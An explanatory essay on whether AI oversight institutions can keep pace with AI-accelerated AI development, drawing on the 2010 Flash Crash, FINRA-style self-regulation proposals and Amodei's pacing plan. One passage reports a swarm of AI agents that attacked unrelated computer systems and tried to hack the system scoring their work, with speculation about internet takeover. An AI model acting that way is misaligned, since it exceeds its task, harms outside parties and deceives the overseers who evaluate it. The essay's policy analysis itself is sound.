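# Can oversight institutions keep pace when AI speeds up its own development?

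## What it means for oversight to keep pace, and why markets are the comparison

Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they now use those models to do much of the work of building the next ones. The legislatures, agencies and outside testers that oversee them work at the pace of bills, budgets and investigations. If AI keeps shortening the time between generations of models, a rule could be out of date by the time it takes effect. People who study the problem disagree about how likely that is and what to do. The nearest precedent is in finance, where computers took over much of the trading in stocks and futures, and regulators had to supervise trades too fast for any person to follow.

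### How AI takes part in building AI

Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own practice, *When AI builds itself*, divides AI development into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up the machines and overseeing model training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

Engineering is the part of AI development that AI has automated most. By May 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. An automated Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged.

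In research, people still choose most of the questions, but Claude increasingly runs the experiments. Anthropic describes a project in which a team of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings and tried again. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. However, humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

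Models also supply some of their own training material. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics. A model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the next stage of training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. Evaluation is partly automatic too. When Anthropic measures how often Claude completes a coding session successfully, another copy of Claude judges the session.

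AI R&D automation is the broad term for using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is narrower. It refers to a loop in which each AI system helps build a better one, which then helps more. "Full" recursive self-improvement means that the loop runs without meaningful human direction. People use the term loosely, but Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which the company says it does not yet have. In a July 2026 note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, separate the question of how much AI may speed up AI research from whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

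The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since design is an intellectual activity. It could then design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

Salvaggio, who quotes Good's passage, doubts that current systems are on this path. Today's agents are many copies of one trained model, and Salvaggio expects a closed loop of them to converge on the same few ideas. This is a serious objection to full recursive self-improvement. But Good started from a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, and oversight could fall behind well before that point if partial automation is enough to shorten the interval between models. METR (2026) similarly criticized an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 for missing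 the possibility that AI research speeds up substantially before automation is complete.

### Who oversees frontier developers

Several bodies oversee AI developers, and their powers differ widely. In the United States, the binding rules come mostly from states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and seek fines. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US government's testing centre, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, examine models by agreement with the developers.

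Private evaluators have only the access that developers grant and the freedom to publish their conclusions. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company by partnering with the companies and requesting information. This can work fairly well. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published a review of it. In its later review of the February risk report, METR said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But private evaluators cannot compel anyone to answer, and Salvaggio notes that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors.

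Most of these arrangements developed around the public release of models. AI R&D automation does not need a release because it relies on internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including for research, whether or not anyone outside can use it. Anthropic's chart of code output per engineer lists the date staff got access to its Mythos Preview model separately from the model's release date.

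### Response lag, and a test of keeping pace

Response lag is the time from an event or a new capability to a working regulatory measure. It has four steps. Someone has to detect the change, which may mean noticing it or working out what it was. Someone with authority has to decide to act. Officials then have to write rules, usually with a comment period, and enforce them, which takes staff, data and often a compliance deadline for firms. A delay at any step delays the measure, so a regulator that drafts quickly can still be very late if it learns of the problem late.

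An oversight measure keeps pace if it takes effect while its drafters' assumptions about the technology still hold. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If developers learn to get the same capabilities from much less computation, that threshold will still be enforceable, but the models it was meant to catch will fall below it.

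Let *L* be the response lag and *T* the time that the condition lasts, both counted from the same starting point. The measure keeps pace when *L* is smaller than *T*, and its useful life is *T* − *L*. If a rule takes two years to arrive and the condition lasts three, the rule is useful for one year. The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, so a factor of 2 means two years of earlier progress in one year. (A factor of 2 is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic's past year, as Salvaggio reports it.) At that factor, if the condition depends wholly on AI progress, *T* falls from three years to eighteen months. The rule still takes two years, so it comes into force six months too late.

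Not every condition becomes outdated this way. A duty to report serious incidents assumes very little about how capable a model is, so it should last much longer than a numerical threshold. The test therefore only makes sense when applied to each measure separately, and whether oversight can keep pace may depend on the kind of rule. A rule can also pass the test because it arrives in time, but still be badly designed.

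### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human action. High-frequency trading is the variety that relies on very fast reaction and very short holding periods. It makes a good comparison partly because comparisons are scarce. Fitsilis (2019), in *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms*, found only a few cases in which legislators had written provisions for algorithms as such, and one of the two exceptions he names is MiFID, the European Union's directive on financial markets. (The other is the EU's data protection regulation.)

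Markets are also unusually well documented. American markets have two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures. Private industry bodies called self-regulatory organisations, such as FINRA for brokers, write and enforce binding rules under a government agency's supervision. For the futures market at the centre of the 2010 crash, the CFTC had an audit trail, a record from which a regulator can reconstruct who did what and when.

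The staffs of the two agencies investigated the crash together, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes their final report at length. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, on a day when markets were already unsettled, a large mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program it used aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster when others traded more.

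At first, high-frequency traders and investors who planned to hold the contracts for longer bought them. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes while the price dropped quickly. Then the buyers withdrew, and by 2:45:28 the orders waiting to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. Futures trading then paused automatically for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to climb.

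Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below the securities' 2:40 prices. Some shares changed hands for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The futures price had nearly returned to its starting level by 3:08, when the 36-minute episode ended.

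Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the fastest programs had malfunctioned or traded differently during the crash, using the CFTC's records for that day and the three days before it. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked those that bought and sold all day while holding very little, and classed the 16 busiest as High Frequency Traders. These 16 had made up about 34% of all trading volume on the earlier days. The researchers then compared, second by second, how traders' holdings moved with the price. As the price fell, this pattern did not change significantly for the High Frequency Traders, but it did for the slower accounts of the same kind, which the researchers call Market Makers.

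The High Frequency Traders also never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, which was small compared with a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further as they did so. The researchers caution that this kind of comparison cannot show what caused what, and their 16 accounts may represent only some high-frequency strategies. But the fastest traders were behaving much as they did on any other day, so a supervisor who inspected their programs the week before might well have found nothing wrong.

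### Speed of operation and speed of change

The two agencies' staffs released preliminary findings on 18 May 2010 and their final report on 30 September, according to the dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. It took them nearly five months to explain 36 minutes of trading. The explanation was still useful in September because the same kinds of program were trading the same contracts on the same exchanges. Rules took even longer, but the market was still recognisable when they arrived. The problem also persisted for years, and Kirilenko and colleagues point to a similar sudden swing in the market for US government bonds in October 2014.

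The market regulators faced a high speed of operation, which is how fast a technology acts once it is running. Speed of change is how fast a more capable technology replaces it. A slow institution can handle fast operation by installing a fast safeguard in advance, as the futures exchange had done with its automatic pause. Fast change is harder to handle, because any safeguard relies on assumptions about a technology that may soon be replaced.

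In 2017, Irene Aldridge and Steve Krawciw argued that trading decisions made in microseconds had outrun risk checks that firms carried out only periodically. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), they argue instead that the controls firms built for algorithmic trading assume fixed decision rules, which someone can validate once and then rely on until the next review. A model that its owner keeps retraining breaks that assumption, however slowly it trades. Their evidence concerns controls inside firms, not government regulators, and part of it is an informal LinkedIn poll. Their count from official filings is firmer evidence, and it shows that of 75 large American money managers that disclose using AI, only 24 report a formal policy for governing it.

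AI overseers have both problems at once, because AI agents operate quickly and the models behind them are replaced quickly. On Anthropic's test of research judgement, the company's best model was Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview by April 2026. Those five months are about as long as the SEC and CFTC staffs needed for their report. An investigation of an AI accident that took as long might end after the developer had stopped using the model involved.

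Trading technology changed too, so its difference from AI is partly one of degree. But it is also one of kind, because automating AI R&D makes the speed of change depend on the systems being supervised, and a faster trading program did not help write its replacement. Lessons from the markets about speed of operation should therefore apply to AI better than lessons about how long a regulator can take to act.

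### Three views

On one view, oversight institutions can keep pace if governments build them for speed. That might mean powers granted in advance, measures that trigger automatically, or embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's). On a second view, no such reform will be enough, and AI development itself has to slow down. A common proposal is a required waiting period, which proponents call a speed limit, before a developer may use a new model to develop the next one. On the third view, governments should not write new rules aimed at self-acceleration.

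Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI research is accelerating and how long regulators take to respond. Someone who expects an acceleration factor of about 2 and a response lag of a year has little need for a waiting period, but with a factor of 10 and a lag of four years, it is hard to see what else would work. The three camps also disagree about whether automatic halts, like the five-second one that worked well in the futures market in 2010, would give overseers any useful time in AI, and whether overseers can see enough of what happens inside a developer to know when to use one. They differ too on how much legal duties on firms can achieve where outside supervision is too slow, and on whether overseers could become faster, perhaps with the help of AI.

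## The case that institutions can keep pace if they are built for speed

People who think oversight can keep pace argue that agencies are slow because of arrangements that legislatures chose, often for good reasons, and can change for AI without giving up public control. Agencies notice changes in AI late because developers hold the relevant information and government salaries attract few people who could interpret it. Rules take a long time to write because administrative law usually requires public notice and comment. Enforcement depends on budgets that Congress controls.

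Supporters have two main ideas for building faster institutions. One is to let a private body write many of the rules under a government agency's supervision, as American law does for stockbrokers. The other is to give governments legal powers and sources of information now, so they do not have to start from nothing in an emergency.

### Why FINRA is the model

FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for American brokers, is the usual template. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Mark Thomas, April 2026) sets out the case for copying it. Every brokerage firm has to belong to FINRA, which has a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of the SEC, its supervisor. The money comes from industry fees, so FINRA can hire and pay people without waiting for Congress.

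FINRA can also change its rules in two ways. A wholesale revision goes through public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. Thomas would treat updates to testing benchmarks and evaluation methods as minor changes. Those parts of an AI rule are likely to go out of date first, so this would almost eliminate the delay in writing rules where it does the most harm. It would still take time to notice that a benchmark is out of date.

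Suppose a developer's new model scores above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the rules Thomas imagines, the developer must then run more tests before releasing the model. If the results are poor, it must add safeguards or withhold the model. If the first test becomes too easy for newer models, the SRO can replace it with a harder one without changing the rest of the rule.

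Compulsory membership also changes what firms are willing to accept. Thomas points to Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models, arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and to OpenAI, which cut its testing time before release. A rule that binds every frontier developer removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. A statute could also let the firms agree on common standards without breaking antitrust law.

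### Thomas's design

Three months later, Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) described how such a body would run. Membership would be compulsory for any organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. The supervising agency would update it and eventually replace it with a test of capability. The agency could also designate individual firms that had clearly organised themselves to avoid membership. Thomas withholds this power from the SRO because its existing members would gain from setting the boundary in their own favour.

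The supervising agency would grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre for AI models. Thomas would move CAISI's testing of frontier models out of its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but keep it within the Commerce Department. The agency would approve the SRO's rules and budget, hear appeals, and enforce the rules itself if the SRO failed to. It would not be politically independent, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore relies on the SRO's board for independence. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

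Developers would elect some of the governors, but independent governors, who have no material business ties to a member, would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. In the April version, each firm had its own seat. A new independent governor would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. The precedent is FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, but that public majority may not last. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to allow an industry majority, which would undo a safeguard dating from a 1996 enforcement action against its predecessor. An AI statute would need to require the independent majority in its own text, or a supervisor friendly to the industry could allow its removal.

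An SRO may have little reason to keep its rules current. Thomas expects that, without pressure, it would write one set that satisfied the statute and then stop. The supervisor could therefore request a rule on a named subject by a statutory deadline, and impose its own if the SRO's rule was late or inadequate. The request power is modeled on electricity regulation, where the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the industry's reliability body to propose a standard, and the power to impose a rule is modeled on the SEC's power to rewrite the rules of the SROs it supervises. The threat of an imposed rule works only if the supervisor could write a decent one without the industry's help, and the SRO model exists partly because agencies find that hard. Building the supervisor around CAISI's testers partly addresses this problem.

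The SRO's examiners would audit developers across a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. The most important provision for AI R&D automation is that even models meant only for a developer's internal use would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment. A company could not use a new model to help build its successor until then. This is close to the waiting periods that supporters of slower development want, except that passing the evaluations would end the wait.

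Thomas assumes that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, and would have the SRO pay that. Staff on loan from the developers would help draft rules, and safety officers inside each company could need a licence from the SRO to sign off evaluations. A levy on the companies that supply computing power would fund the SRO, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy as a share of spending on compute. Self-acceleration probably means more spending on compute, so the SRO's budget would tend to grow along with the work it oversees, which an annual appropriation would not guarantee.

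Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Cloud companies could offer a foreign model to American customers only once the SRO had certified the version they were deploying. For models whose trained weights anyone can download, the supervisor would keep a register of cleared versions. Thomas concedes that a determined user could get around these controls, and expects them to work better on businesses than on individuals.

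### What became of the proposals

Three more prominent versions appeared within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. Google published a framework in June that adopted FINRA's structure and, according to Thomas, called the new body a "FARO". It would also cover foreign models. In the long run, Google wants countries to test their own firms' models and recognise one another's approvals.

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. A board of independent technical experts would review models, and the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for cyber and biological threats. Constantin (2026) writes in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if needed. Thomas thinks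 that Hassabis puts too much weight on scientific eminence, and that a governor who has to stand up to the companies should be more like an activist investor.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the government's version of a FINRA-like regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan would have put the new regulator under the SEC and let both Wall Street and Silicon Valley help set safety standards. It did not specify which tests the regulator would require, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. Thomas grants that the SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising SROs, but notes that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

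Hassabis wanted a body operating before the end of the year, but by early December 2026 the United States had no supervised SRO for AI, and the plan had split into several voluntary plans. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting, 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

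Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without the government and hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certify outside auditors. But no agency would supervise it, its enforcement powers are undefined, and Meta would probably escape its first round of assessments. It would have FINRA's industry expertise but not the compulsory membership and government veto that Thomas counts among the model's key features. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that even supervised self-regulatory organizations should have only a narrow role and cannot replace public oversight.

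The White House made a voluntary accord with six companies in September. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House presented it as working with the industry instead of regulating it. In December the companies set deadlines of 31 December for hiring an outside auditor and forming an internal safety team, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards for technical safety controls. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The government's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should respond to AI. That period ends in mid-February.

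The deadlines show that companies and officials can reach voluntary agreements quickly. But they provide little evidence of how fast a binding SRO for AI could work, because nobody has built one. The response lag also includes the time it takes to set up the institution, so an SRO that can change a rule in a day will still be late if Congress takes three years to create it.

The Long-Term Stock Exchange, which like other stock exchanges is a self-regulatory organization under the SEC, has filed proposed AI safety standards with the agency. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes a requirement for annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI risk policies. These standards need no new statute. However, companies choose where to list their shares, so one that disliked the standards could go to another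 exchange.

### Powers prepared in advance

Governments could also prepare now and decide later what they need to regulate. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that nobody can predict what the most powerful AI systems will be able to do, so detailed rules written now would probably be bad. But recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting legal powers take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will be too late to respond proportionately. The paper therefore recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now and spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate later.

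Many of Winter and Bullock's recommendations concern information. Developers would report safety test results and security measures to a federal office, in addition to what state reporting laws already require them to publish. Employees could warn a designated agency about a serious danger even if their employer had broken no law. Agencies would set up secure ways to share what they learned before an emergency, because they could not do it in a week. Winter and Bullock also favour rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs. Officials would therefore do much of the work of detecting, deciding and drafting before the event from which response lag is measured.

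The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. But the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Powers that one administration creates by executive order may be gone when the next one needs them, which is a reason to put them in a statute.

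Statutes are hard to change. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes spending before the final run, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but Winter and Bullock are probably right that the threshold would have been nearly obsolete within months. Changing it would have required a new bill. They propose that the statute name the kind of model it targets and leave the definition to a regulator, who can revise it much faster.

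Earlier drafts of SB 1047 had a definition of that kind. Legislators probably added the fixed sum to assure startups that the law would never reach them, so the flexibility that helps a regulator keep up also worries the firms it might regulate. And an updatable threshold helps only with the features that the statute leaves open. The EU's AI Office has wide discretion over which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, but the AI Act itself ties the rules to models rather than to the companies that make them. It is already unclear when a modified model counts as a new one that triggers separate duties. That question would be much harder to answer if a developer's AI agents adjusted its internal models every day, and the AI Office could not resolve it by changing a threshold.

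In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Officials acted fast because they already had the legal power. But both companies called the measures excessive for the safety problems that officials had identified, and informal negotiations later ended the restrictions. This supports Winter and Bullock's warning that a government with authority but too little technical preparation will tend to act clumsily. It also suggests that legal power is easier to prepare than technical capacity.

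### The constitutional objection

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts require any private body to which Congress gives coercive power to remain subordinate to public officials, who keep the final say. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that this requirement defeats much of the purpose of a self-regulatory organization for AI. Loose supervision lets a private body exercise public power without enough accountability, while tight supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

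Frazier's evidence is the history of FINRA's industry. After Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the exchanges largely governed themselves, and the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, described the government's role as keeping a shotgun "behind the door". The exchanges performed disappointingly, and in 1975 Congress subjected more of their rules and disciplinary decisions to federal approval or review and gave the SEC more power to change the rules itself. Frazier expects the same to happen to an AI body, because the power to keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market would lead to demands for close federal supervision.

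In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage through an expedited procedure before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Expulsion would have shut the firm out of the securities business. The equivalent in AI is an order that takes a developer's model out of use, which may be too urgent to wait for a second body to repeat the analysis.

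The ruling, though, was a preliminary decision about expulsion, and it did not stop FINRA from drafting rules or examining firms. Under Thomas's July design, the supervising agency would also handle the gravest cases, including those that call for suspending a released model. The SRO's own measures, such as extra tests and closer monitoring, are much less like shutting a firm down.

The objection is stronger against the fast track for minor rules. In April, Thomas wrote that letting changes take effect immediately, subject to later reversal, solves the problem of pace. The July article says that the nondelegation doctrine bars SRO rules from taking effect without government approval. FINRA does have a fast track, so there may be room for an AI version, perhaps with the agency approving whole categories of update in advance. But the SRO could move no faster than the agency if an official had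 to approve each new benchmark.

Thomas defends the SRO mainly by pointing to what Congress is willing to do. Thomas grants that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including market salaries, money from industry and freedom from the usual rule-making timetable. But it has never given them to a direct regulator, and it has repeatedly combined them in SROs, for futures trading and the electricity grid as well as for securities. This is a good reason to prefer an SRO for getting expert staff and steady funding. Frazier accepts that an SRO may keep much of its expertise and daily work even under heavy supervision. However, Thomas's reply does not show that approvals would be quick, and what Congress did for brokers and power companies cannot show that it will do the same for AI.

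Frazier also thinks a faster system is possible, and would divide the work among several private bodies, such as one for cyber risks under the government's cybersecurity agency and one for biological risks under the Department of Health and Human Services. These bodies could update technical standards continuously. Decisions to suspend a model or punish a developer would stay with a federal agency, or take effect only after a prompt independent review. The statute would set deadlines for that review and specify whether a model could stay in use during an appeal.

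The deadlines would also improve Thomas's design, which has a chain of appeals with no time limits. Dividing the work by subject is less promising for AI that speeds up its own development, because that risk is neither cyber nor biological and no existing agency regulates AI research. Frazier would leave questions that fit no single domain to CAISI, which currently tests only the models that developers agree to show it.

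## The case that AI development must be slowed for oversight to work

A supervised industry body and powers prepared in advance could each shorten the response lag, but neither could eliminate it. People who want AI development slowed expect AI to help build its successors so quickly that, because of the remaining lag, even a well-designed institution would run out of time. They therefore want governments to regulate how fast developers move from one model to the next.

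### The argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Overseeing a new model takes some minimum time, because people have to test it, understand the results and decide what to do.
2. AI R&D automation shortens the time between one model and the next.
3. Once that interval is shorter than the minimum, no institution can finish with one model before the developer has moved on to another.
4. Competition stops developers from protecting the interval themselves, so a rule has to protect it.

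Suppose testing, interpretation and a decision take four months in total, and a developer's major models come a year apart. If that interval shrinks in proportion as AI progress accelerates, an acceleration factor of 3 cuts it to four months. Above 3, the next model arrives before the overseers have decided about the last one. Overseers who worked twice as fast would keep up only until the factor reached 6.

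The minimum time oversight takes is easiest to see in a legislature. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to greet another tree. Meanwhile, engineers at Anthropic now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code does not mean proportionally faster progress, but Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it has become better at building AI.

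The claim that no institution could act at all is much less obvious. Incident reporting and emergency powers don't depend on examining one model before the next arrives, so the argument is strongest for oversight that examines models one at a time. Even with that kind of oversight, a law can make the developer wait for the result, as Thomas's design does. Supporters of a slowdown mostly want the wait to continue even if the model passes, and they doubt that a few months would be enough.

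Safety researchers also need time. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes between the ability to build more capable AI safely, the ability to judge how risky a given step would be, and the ability to hold back when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Much of the case for slowing down comes from a fear that safety research will fall behind, and that fear would remain even if regulators were quick.

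### Who is asking for limits

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter had 1,134 signers at first, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The total later passed 1,300, according to the think tank IFP. The signers include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

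The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, so that governments and companies could slow it if they needed more time. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its signers say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

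"Pacing" has become the usual word for slowing AI development, partly because it sounds milder than a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) agrees that AI is already moving too fast for institutions to keep up. Leicht also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents attack plans that supporters don't have, and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive.

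Amodei's September essay gives the fullest account of why a developer might want to slow down. In 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause, Amodei saw little use for the extra time because models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Current models show plenty of it, and Amodei now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend).

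An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had also alarmed Amodei. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the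 heads of several large AI companies endorsed the essay within hours, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented.

The Future of Life Institute wants governments to go further. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, calls on countries to press companies for immediate limits that last until research has made the practice safe. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged the same. This demand is stricter than a waiting period because the limits would end only when a condition is met, which could take many years. It also leaves open who would decide that the research had succeeded.

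### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

1. A developer would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run.
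3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. For a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, by blocking models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

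The waiting period is the most novel of these, and Parekh believes no head of a frontier developer had proposed one before. It targets full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do but may be able to do soon. Developers have used AI for years for routine work such as filtering data, and Amodei does not want to forbid that. The waiting period is meant to distinguish between the two without banning AI from research altogether.

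Ninety days might be long enough for testers to examine a model, but it is less than the nearly five months American regulators needed to explain the Flash Crash, and far less than a legislature needs to pass a law. The wait covers only the early part of the time institutions need to respond, so the powers to extend it and to block a model matter at least as much as its length. Without those powers, evaluators could find a serious problem on the last day and be unable to stop the developer from going ahead. The slowdown might also be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by about four months.

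Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they had complied with the law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. But Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks that some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. Either way, overseers would have to wait for the ordinary legislative process to finish before they got their protected interval.

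### A competitor asking for regulation

Anthropic sells AI models in the market these rules would govern, and it has begun to apply some of the rules to itself. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security teams can use it. The wait could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

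Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company plans to use the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Over 100 more technical staff are moving to safety and security work.

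Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic can end them when it likes. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposes to require by law. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". It may be, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

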